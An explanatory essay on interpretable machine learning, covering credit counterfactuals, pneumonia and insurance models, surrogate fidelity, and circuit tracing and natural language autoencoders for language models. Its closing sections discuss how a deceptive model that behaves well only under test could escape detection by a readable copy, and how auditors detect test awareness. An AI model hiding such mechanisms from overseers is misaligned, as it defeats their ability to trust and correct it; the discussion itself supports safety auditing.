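An applicant earns 30,000, has been in the job for two years and has one missed payment on file, so the score is 30 + 10 − 10 = 30. They would have been approved with an income of 40,000, four years in the job, or no missed payment. If the missed payment is a mistake in the records, the applicant would be alerted to it only if the lender reported the third variation. A lender could truthfully report only the income variation, which would give the applicant no reason to check the file. The Court's suggestion does not settle which variations a lender must report.

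Counterfactuals can also be useless as advice. Blattner and colleagues asked companies to find changes, preferably no more than four per person, that would get each of the 3,000 refused applicants accepted within a year. They then made these changes in the data and ran the models again.

| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants accepted afterwards | Changes larger than any seen in a year |
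|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The most successful tool for XGBoost got 98% of applicants accepted, but it needed an average of 235 changes per applicant, too many for anyone to follow in a letter. The least successful tool got 7% accepted with four changes. Changing one input has little effect in a model with hundreds of them, because each counts for little and several may describe the same debt.

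These figures may be too pessimistic about the people most likely to benefit. The sample included applicants far above the 10% limit, for whom no realistic change would have been enough, and the study did not report separately on those close to the limit. It also did not account for the side effects of each change. Someone who pays off a credit card improves several inputs at once, which would make approval easier, but someone who pays it off with a new personal loan may gain nothing.

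The reasons for a refusal also often differed from the suggested changes. For between a quarter and just over a third of applicants, depending on the model, a company's four reasons and its suggested changes had no feature in common. They can differ because a past bankruptcy, for example, may be the main reason for a refusal but impossible to change within a year. A counterfactual that meets the Court's suggestion may therefore fail to give the principal reasons that American law requires.

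### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Advice about the future is also not what an applicant needs if they think the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestability. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the decision and looks for a way to change their circumstances, while one contesting it looks for evidence that it was mistaken.

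They prove that counterfactuals give only weak evidence of this kind. Suppose the lender says the applicant would have got the loan with an extra 100 a year in income. The applicant objects that two people so alike should get the same decision. If the applicant is right, the lender has misjudged one of the two, but the mistake may have been approving the slightly richer person, so the counterfactual doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. The objection may also be wrong, since every cut-off separates some people who are almost identical.

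We can conclude even less from LIME's explanations. If they indicate that asking for a larger loan would raise the chance of approval, the model may well be inaccurate for some similar cases, though the inaccuracy might be too small to change any decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should count for more.

**Disagreement between equally good models.** A lender could train 20 models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. Suppose 12 refuse an applicant and eight approve. The outcome then depends on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to look at the case. At least eight of the 20 models (40%) are wrong, whichever decision the applicant's data warrant. This does not mean that the refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because the eight approvals might be the mistakes. Agreement among all 20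 would not prove the refusal correct, since they could share a fault.

If an applicant's file contains an error and the model approves the loan once the error is corrected, the lender can't defend the refusal without arguing that its own model is wrong. To find this out, applicants need to see the data the lender held about them and try a limited number of alternative inputs in the model.

The model may be missing evidence that would change the assessment, such as a signed contract for a better job. More evidence should on average lead to fewer mistakes, but the lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

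The second kind of evidence partly fixes the problem with the counterfactual reply, because a "what if" query is a counterfactual that the applicant chooses. In the example above, an applicant who knows that the missed payment is an error can ask the lender to remove it and run the model again, which raises the score from 30 to 40. This counterfactual is a strong ground for reversal, unlike the earlier one about income, because it rests on a fact the applicant can prove. The method works however opaque the model is.

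Lenders have reasons to resist. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that queries could expose proprietary information, that training extra models costs money and that staff would have to consider whatever applicants send in. They also argue that the GDPR should be read as granting access to all this evidence, but the Court has not decided that it does. The right to submit missing evidence has the strongest legal basis, since the GDPR and the new directive both let people state their point of view, though neither obliges the lender to change its decision.

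## Pneumonia risk and insurance prices from models people can read

A lender that uses a readable model doesn't need a second model to explain its refusals. Hospitals and insurers also have reasons to want readable models. In the 1990s, researchers who hoped to test machine learning on pneumonia patients gave up their most accurate model, a neural network, because they couldn't tell what dangerous patterns it had learned. Insurers usually have to document their prices for a regulator, and one published method uses an opaque model to help build a readable price table.

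### The asthma rule

The goal of the pneumonia project was to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home, which costs less and can be safer than a hospital stay. Its main data came from 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died.

One of the project's methods learned rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the most accurate set of rules was right 89.9% of the time. The researchers couldn't simply choose that set, because it called almost everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 test patients who died. When they counted this mistake 30 times as heavily as the opposite one, the program chose rules that called 35% of patients low risk, and only 1% of those patients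 died. These rules were right only 44.6% of the time, but they met the doctors' target of a death rate of about 1% among low-risk patients.

On one of the project's data sets, the rule learner also found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

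The pattern would have been dangerous because the model was meant to help decide who needed a hospital bed. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, but 25% would die at home. The records contain only the 5% death rate, so a model trained on them would recommend sending these patients home. Ambrosino and colleagues had warned of this general problem. All their data came from hospital patients, so using their model meant assuming that patients it classified as low risk would do as well without hospital care.

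The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have tested this by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record, and they knew several fixes, such as retraining the network without that feature. They were more worried about patterns nobody had thought to test. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

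The project therefore used logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. Logistic regression was less accurate than the network, with an area under the curve of 0.77 compared with 0.86 on one data set and a gap of about 0.02 on the data set of 14,199 patients.

### A sum of curves

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a more flexible readable model. In logistic regression, every extra year of age adds the same amount to the score. An additive model, the kind that Tan and colleagues fitted to COMPAS, has a curve for each feature instead. Caruana and colleagues also added terms for pairs of features:

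score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is a correction that depends on features i and j together. As in ProPublica's regression, the risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to 14% if nothing else contributes. A temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1 more and raises the risk to 30%. A doctor can add up these numbers and see how much each fact contributed.

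The model needs pair terms when the effect of one feature depends on another. The risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. A grid of colours can show the score for each combination of age and cancer, which two separate curves can't do. The training program fits the single curves first, then searches for pairs that explain the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

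The table gives the area under the curve for this task and for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The random forest and the boosted trees (XGBoost is a model of this type) are the opaque models included for comparison.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
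| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs ranked first on the pneumonia task and practically tied for first on the other. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana had worked on the networks of the 1990s, and AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes the new model as just as accurate as those networks on this data.

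The second task had 3,956 features, and the finished model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read in full. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by their effect on a particular patient's predicted risk. One patient's risk was high mainly because of facts such as 19 hospital stays in the past year. Unlike a local surrogate, this method explains the prediction exactly, but someone who reads only the top terms could miss a harmful pattern in the others.

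### Editing the model

The additive model also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Its asthma term has only two scores, one for patients with asthma and one for those without, so a doctor can remove the term by setting both to zero or give patients with asthma a higher score. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push everyone's predicted risk up or down.

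Removing asthma from the data and retraining, unlike deleting the asthma term from the finished model, changes the other curves. Features that correlate with asthma, such as wheezing, could then absorb its effect and make the pattern harder to see.

The curves showed problems that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more intensive care. The curve for heart rate had a gap between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero.

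However, the curves don't show why risk rises or falls. Risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Retirement might explain the first jump, and doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but Caruana and colleagues could not rule out chance or the influence of other features. Doctors recognised the asthma pattern as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse.

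In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers and a physician used software called GAM Changer to edit a model of the same data. They removed the effect of asthma, smoothed the jump at age 86, and raised the score for patients over 100, whom the original model scored like people 30 years younger. The last edit reduced accuracy by 0.0004.

That number can't show whether the edit was right. Test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, so those with asthma also benefited from intensive care. A model that wrongly predicts low risk for them will score well, and correcting it may lower the score. Judging the edit requires medical knowledge or data on patients treated at home.

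People can also make a model worse by editing it. When seven data scientists tried the software on a loan model, they disagreed about a curve that lowered the predicted chance of repayment for people with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense because such people may have little experience with loans, but two of those five removed it anyway. One said they did not want to punish people for having no debt. Two participants also edited models at work because odd patterns are hard to explain to refused applicants, but such edits also change who gets a loan.

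### A price table built with an opaque model's help

The pneumonia researchers trained their readable models on patient records alone. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) describes a procedure, maidrr, that uses an opaque model as an intermediate step to produce a table for predicting how many claims a driver will make. This prediction is a large part of setting the price of car insurance.

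1. **Train an opaque model.** They used boosted trees, with between 474 and 3,216 trees per model.
2. **Measure the effect of each feature.** To find the effect of being 20 years old, the software sets every policyholder's age to 20, leaves their other details alone, runs the opaque model and averages the outputs. It repeats this for every age. The result is called partial dependence.
3. **Group similar values.** Ages with similar averages go into one group. A feature that ends up with only one group drops out of the table.
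4. **Find pairs.** The software looks for pairs of features that the opaque model treats jointly and groups their combinations in the same way.
5. **Fit the table to real claims.** A generalised linear model, the type of model insurers commonly use for pricing, learns a multiplier for each group.

In step 3, the software chooses the number of groups k that minimises

Σ w(z − z̃)² + λ log k

where z is the average output for a value, z̃ is the average for its group, w is the share of policyholders with that value, and λ sets the price of an extra group. Suppose four equally common ages have averages of 0.20, 0.19, 0.12 and 0.11, and λ is 0.001.

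| Groups | Error from grouping | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001625 | 0 | 0.001625 |
| 2 | 0.000025 | 0.000301 | 0.000326 |
| 3 | 0.000013 | 0.000477 | 0.000490 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.000602 | 0.000602 |

Two groups give the lowest total, so the first two ages share one multiplier and the last two share another. The software picks λ by trying many values and checking which resulting table best predicts claims that were not used to build it.

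Setting everyone's age to 20 creates some impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with decades of driving history. Henckaerts and colleagues compared their averages with those from a method designed for correlated features and found similar curves, especially where they had plenty of data. They use the averages only to form groups, so an error in an average can produce a poor grouping but doesn't directly enter the price.

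The finished table is easy to use. In the portfolio with the fewest features, an older man with no mileage limit in an average region has a predicted 0.09 claims a year. The multiplier is 1.72 for a woman, 1.09 for a young driver and 0.47 for a limit of 8,000 km a year. For a young woman with that limit, the table therefore predicts 0.09 × 1.72 × 1.09 × 0.47, or about 0.08 claims a year. Anyone reading the table can also see that it uses sex, which EU rules no longer allow insurers to use to set prices.

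### How much accuracy the table loses

Henckaerts and colleagues tested maidrr on six car insurance portfolios, each with between 67,856 and 677,925 policyholders. They measured accuracy by Poisson deviance, a standard measure of error for predicted counts, and compared maidrr's table with two surrogates fitted directly to the opaque model's outputs.

| Model | Average increase in error over the opaque model | Average fidelity (R²) |
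|---|---|---|
| maidrr table | 0.64% | 0.90 |
| Decision tree surrogate | 1.97% | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | 4.79% | 0.75 |

The maidrr table's loss ranged from 0.03% to 1.80%. The table also matched the opaque model more closely than the two surrogates, even though it was the only one of the three fitted to real claims. The surrogates were at a disadvantage because the tree was limited to four levels and the linear model to straight lines.

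These losses may understate the practical difference. Chance largely determines who has an accident in a given year, so no model can remove most of the error, and a small percentage of the total error may be a large share of the error a model can remove. Henckaerts and colleagues don't report a final test on policies kept out of the whole procedure. They also don't compare maidrr with a similar table built without the opaque model, so it isn't clear how much the opaque model helped.

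Two models can have similar average errors and still make very different predictions for individuals. On the insurance portfolio, the table's error was only 0.49% higher than the opaque model's. But for one invented high-risk driver, the opaque model predicted 0.28 claims a year and the table predicted 0.39, so the table's price would be about a third higher.

### When the copy takes over

In maidrr, the opaque model shapes the table, but the multipliers come from real claims. Other methods train the replacement entirely on the opaque model's outputs. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, does this for neural networks that control a machine or play a game.

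A decision tree fitted only to recordings of the network would soon go wrong, because each small mistake could lead to situations the recordings don't contain. VIPER therefore lets the tree take control, records the situations it reaches, runs the network on them to get the correct actions, and fits the tree again. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm.

A program can check every branch of a small tree, but checking a large network as thoroughly is much harder. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree they had copied from a network never loses at a toy version of the video game Pong. The proof is about the tree, so it holds even where the tree and the network would act differently. Fidelity matters much less once the tree replaces the network, because the tree is no longer used to explain it.

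The replacement's own accuracy then matters most, and high fidelity doesn't guarantee it. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compared three models of people's medical insurance costs.

| Model | Fitted to | R² on real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Real costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model | Real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | The network's outputs | 0.67 |

The linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network, yet it predicted costs worse than the linear model fitted without the network. Eshbaugh's explanation is that the network's advantage lay in the part of its behaviour that a linear model can't copy. That explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the other linear model.

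A surrogate also learns the network's mistakes. Fitting a line to real costs by least squares gives the smallest squared error of any line on those data. Fitting a line to the network's outputs gives the same result only if the network's errors have no linear pattern. If the network tends to overestimate costs for older people, for example, the surrogate will too.

Eshbaugh's gap is surprisingly large, though. If all three models had been fitted by least squares to the same large sample, a linear pattern would have to account for 0.11 of the network's total error of 0.13, and a well-trained network should have removed that pattern. Some of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh trained or tested the models. Eshbaugh mentions several cases like this, but the reported results include only one.

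A second experiment shows that a surrogate can also predict more accurately than the model it imitates. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the areas with the lowest and highest incomes. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in middle-income areas but 0.086 lower in the highest-income areas, although fidelity was about 0.65 in both. The network had probably learned curves that did not continue beyond its training data, which the surrogate could not reproduce because it was a straight line.

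Training a simple model on an opaque model's predictions can still help. TREPAN's trees, which learned from a neural network, did better than those C4.5 learned directly from the data, probably because the network could label extra examples. A linear model with a few weights has less need for extra examples. A surrogate meant to replace an opaque model is therefore worth comparing with the same kind of model trained directly on the real outcomes. Neither method would have prevented the asthma problem, because the misleading pattern was in the outcomes.

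### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, so a few cases in which an opaque model is more accurate don't refute her claim.

Part of Rudin's argument is that people often compare modern opaque models with outdated readable ones. Older tree learners choose one question at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. Newer programs search for the model that minimises

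share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Finding the best set of rules is hard because the number of possible models is enormous, but the program CORELS did it for the Florida crime data in under a minute. Its three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS.

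Rudin also argues that readable models help people improve their data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results and reprocessing the data helped much more, because doing so exposed errors and false assumptions.

The theoretical argument concerns what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, all the models that predict about equally well on a given data set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. The pneumonia data seem to be an example. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight models in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* and found their error rates within one percentage point of each other. The smallest model had about 10 parameters and the neural network about 600.

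One percentage point matters here, since all the error rates were below 1.5% when the models picked out the safest 30% of patients. But the test set of 4,352 patients was too small to rank the models reliably. Cooper and colleagues calculated that showing a significant difference from logistic regression would take at least 27,000 patients, and usually far more.

Models with similar overall accuracy can make mistakes on different patients. When five of the models each selected the 40% of patients they rated safest, together they wrongly included 53 who died. Only seven of these patients were included by all five models, and 21 were each included by only one. Choosing the readable model from such a set may not reduce overall accuracy, but it will change which patients are put at risk.

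The argument is a reason to look for an accurate readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. On the project's other data set, logistic regression performed much worse than the neural network. It also performed worse than XGBoost in the credit study by Blattner and colleagues, although the logistic regression used far fewer features. An additive model might have closed either gap, but neither comparison included one.

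Recent work has strengthened the case for opaque models on tabular data. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN v2, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. It takes a new table's labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it was more accurate on average than boosted trees tuned for hours. On TabArena, a 2025 benchmark of 51 data sets by Nick Erickson and colleagues, pretrained models also did best on small tables, while boosted trees remained strong overall.

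This counts against the Rashomon argument, which seems most convincing for small data sets because many models fit them equally well. Models that fit the same few rows may differ on new ones, and a pretrained model can use what it learned from other tables to choose between them. However, an average across data sets doesn't show how much accuracy a particular hospital or insurer would lose by using a readable model. The hospital or insurer can find out by training a good additive model and an opaque one on its own data and comparing them.

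The case for readable models is much weaker for images. Rudin and Carlson (2019) argue in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that most methods perform similarly in many fields, but they accept that deep neural networks perform best in computer vision. A single pixel means nothing by itself, unlike a fact such as income in a loan file, so a short rule about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative.

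Rudin proposes making part of the network readable. A prototype network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. Users can follow the final sum, but the network still calculates each similarity through many opaque layers, so nobody can follow why it gives two throats a high similarity score.

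Language has the same difficulty because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. A short list of rules can sort simple messages by topic, but nobody has built a fully readable model that can hold a conversation or write software as well as a large language model.

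## A readable copy of part of a language model

A small decision tree can't imitate a large language model well enough to explain it. Researchers can instead make a readable copy of one part of the model, leave the rest as it is, and study one prompt at a time. Anthropic's interpretability team published a detailed method of this kind, called circuit tracing, in March 2025. By December 2026 the team had moved towards more immediate safety work, which relies partly on tools that translate a model's internal activity into English.

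### Replacing neurons with features

A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update in turn. A layer usually has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's list separately.

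An MLP's neurons can be hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the MLPs with a transcoder, a second network that learns to produce an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder uses a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder also uses such features, but it only reconstructs the activity at one point, while a transcoder imitates a step of the calculation.

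In this version, each feature reads the activity at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer k,

a_k = J(E_k x_k)

ŷ_k = D_1k a_1 + D_2k a_2 + … + D_kk a_k

where x_k is the model's activity at that layer, a_k lists how active each feature is, and ŷ_k is the copy of the MLP's output y_k. E and D are learned weights, and J sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

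Σ ‖ŷ_k − y_k‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × d_i × a_i)

The sum on the left is the total copying error over all layers. The sum on the right penalizes active features, where d_i is the size of feature i's output weights, and the researchers choose λ and c. The function tanh rises from 0 and flattens out just below 1, so one strong feature adds less to the penalty than several weak ones. For example, a single feature with c × d × a equal to 3 adds 0.995λ, while three features with a value of 1 each add 2.28λ in total.

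Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders on an experimental 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised copying error of about 11.5%. A Haiku transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. The largest one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The figure therefore does not describe ordinary text, which also includes the easiest tokens, where the replacement model would probably have done better.

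Errors also build up from layer to layer. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activity, but in the replacement model it receives activity that its features in earlier layers have already distorted. The same problem arises when VIPER's decision trees replace a neural network.

### Tracing an acronym

A copy that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on each prompt they study and use the results to correct the copy.

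1. They freeze the attention patterns, so that each token draws on the same earlier tokens, in the same proportions, as in the original run. They also freeze the factors the model uses to rescale its activity.
2. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's.

The corrected copy's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt. Freezing also makes the links between features simple enough to add up:

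influence of feature s on feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a feature receives 3 from one earlier feature, 2 from another and −1 from an error term. Its total input is 4, so it becomes active if its threshold is below 4.

An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the 18-layer model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. Those lead to features for outputting "DAG", and other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

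The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph, although the model had to take account of the N already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" affects the output mainly by changing which words the model attends to. The graph can't show this, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software prunes the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output. The table shows how stronger pruning affects the graph for another acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important parts of the graph is still explained after pruning.

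| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then label features and group similar ones by hand. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat them as one group. No automatic grouping method worked well enough, so the readable diagram depends partly on the researchers' judgement of what is important.

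The team says its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried on Haiku. The published examples come from that quarter.

### An exact match by construction

The corrected copy would match the original even if the transcoder were useless, because the error terms make up any difference. Suppose one step in a model calculates x², and the copy calculates 5x instead. At x = 3 the model gives 9 and the copy gives 15, so the error term is −6 and the corrected copy also gives 9. If x changes to 4 and the error term stays at −6, the model gives 16 and the corrected copy gives 14. At x = 10 they give 100 and 44.

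Changing something and comparing the results can therefore reveal a difference between the copy and the original model even when their outputs match. Ameisen and colleagues made such changes in the original model, usually by reversing the sign of a group of features. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, as expected from the graph. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA" as the first two letters.

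Tests also supported the graph for adding 36 and 59 in Haiku fairly well. The graph has one path that works out the last digit from 6 and 9, and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the estimate of the size mostly remained. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. However, suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92.

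In a broader test, the researchers switched off features in the original model and measured the effects on other features. The graphs' estimates of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measurements. The researchers also made matching changes in the corrected copy and the original. One layer later, the effects in the copy and the original pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

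Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often, but the size of their response to interventions differed more from the original's. Their closer match in outputs therefore did not show that they were more faithful to the original's mechanism. All the interventions kept attention frozen, so they could not test effects that work through attention.

Making a graph easier to read can reduce its faithfulness too. For a prompt about capital cities, the graph from a simpler transcoder, which treats each layer separately, had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder's graph reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The simpler transcoder's graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph is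 wrong.

### Familiar and unfamiliar brackets

A copy that works on familiar text may also fail on different kinds of text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using a task with exact rules. They trained very small, two-layer language models on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. The trained models seemed to calculate the nesting depth in the first layer and use it in the second to find that bracket.

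Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention in the second layer. One method kept only the few directions in which the activity varied most across 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions often differed, so anyone who had studied only the simplified model would have expected the original to fail.

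Another simplification, by contrast, would have made the original model look more reliable than it was. It made the model attend only to the position with the highest attention score, instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original well, except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model did slightly better.

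The researchers found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions matched the original models less closely on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for some predictions than others, perhaps because a task such as matching brackets needs one precise piece of information, while many nearby clues can help predict an ordinary word.

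In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a related result for a much larger model. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the model's internal activity. A simple classifier that used all the activity did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Classifiers that used only about 20 features from a sparse autoencoder did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The study tested detection, not whether a copy reproduces the model's steps, but here too the loss did not show up in results on familiar inputs.

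Circuit tracing has an advantage over the simplified bracket models because its error terms are visible. If the transcoder handles a new prompt badly, much of the influence on the output will come from error terms, so a researcher can see that the graph is incomplete. Researchers get this warning only for prompts they trace.

### What a clean copy can't rule out

Safety researchers want to know whether a model contains a mechanism for deceiving people, such as one that makes it behave well only during tests. Even if they search a readable copy of the model thoroughly and find no such mechanism, the model itself may still contain one. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem.

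A high match rate is weak evidence that a copy reproduces a model's rare behaviors. Suppose a model deceives its users on one prompt in a million, and a copy reproduces everything else it does. A test on 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of including a prompt that reveals the difference. Training also does little to make the transcoder learn the mechanism behind such a rare behavior, because the transcoder has a limited number of features, and those that describe common patterns reduce the total error most.

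The mechanism could also lie in the parts of the model that circuit tracing leaves unexplained. An error term has no incoming arrows, so a graph can't show what produced it. A graph would also miss a mechanism that worked by directing attention to a particular word, as the graph for the acronym missed whatever "National" did.

Positive findings are easier to trust because researchers can test a suspicious path found in the copy by intervening on the same features in the original model. If the original's behaviour changes as predicted, the path matters there too, even if the copy is wrong about much else. The copy is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for faults than for showing that the original has none.

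### Translating activity into English

Someone still has to work out what transcoder features mean. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's activations in words. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, these descriptions can't be checked directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. The method instead checks whether a separate model can recover the activation from the description.

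1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives a list of activations from one layer in the place where a word would normally go. It writes a few paragraphs about them.
2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the same layer, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error further.

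If h is the original list and z is the text, the two models minimise the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. They first trained both models on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

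The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language keep the descriptions in understandable English.

The researchers tested one description by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model would normally follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the model's activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and made related changes, such as carrots to cheese. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added a scaled-up version of the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings,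 but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

These descriptions have also helped find the cause of a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data that confirmed the idea. Someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

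### When the text is false

The descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might include a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually fit the theme of the passage, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. So they read the descriptions for recurring themes rather than details.

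According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of false claims did not fall as training went on, although the reconstructions improved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the text is true, because it shows only that the text contains enough information to regenerate the activation. The wrong king's name may be almost as useful for this as the right one, since both suggest the same dynasty.

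Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on tasks closer to an auditor's, such as finding knowledge that a model has but doesn't reveal, telling whether a hint misled it, and detecting when it silently makes something up. Results on every task improved early in training, but some later got worse. Someone who watched only the reconstruction score could therefore train the tool past its most useful point. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims and improved the results with several extensions, some of which use activity from more than one layer and token.

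A description is even harder to check when it concerns something that never appears in the model's output. The method is important for detecting when a model's activity represents the conversation as a test but its answer doesn't mention this. There is no independent record of what the model represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used indirect evidence. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

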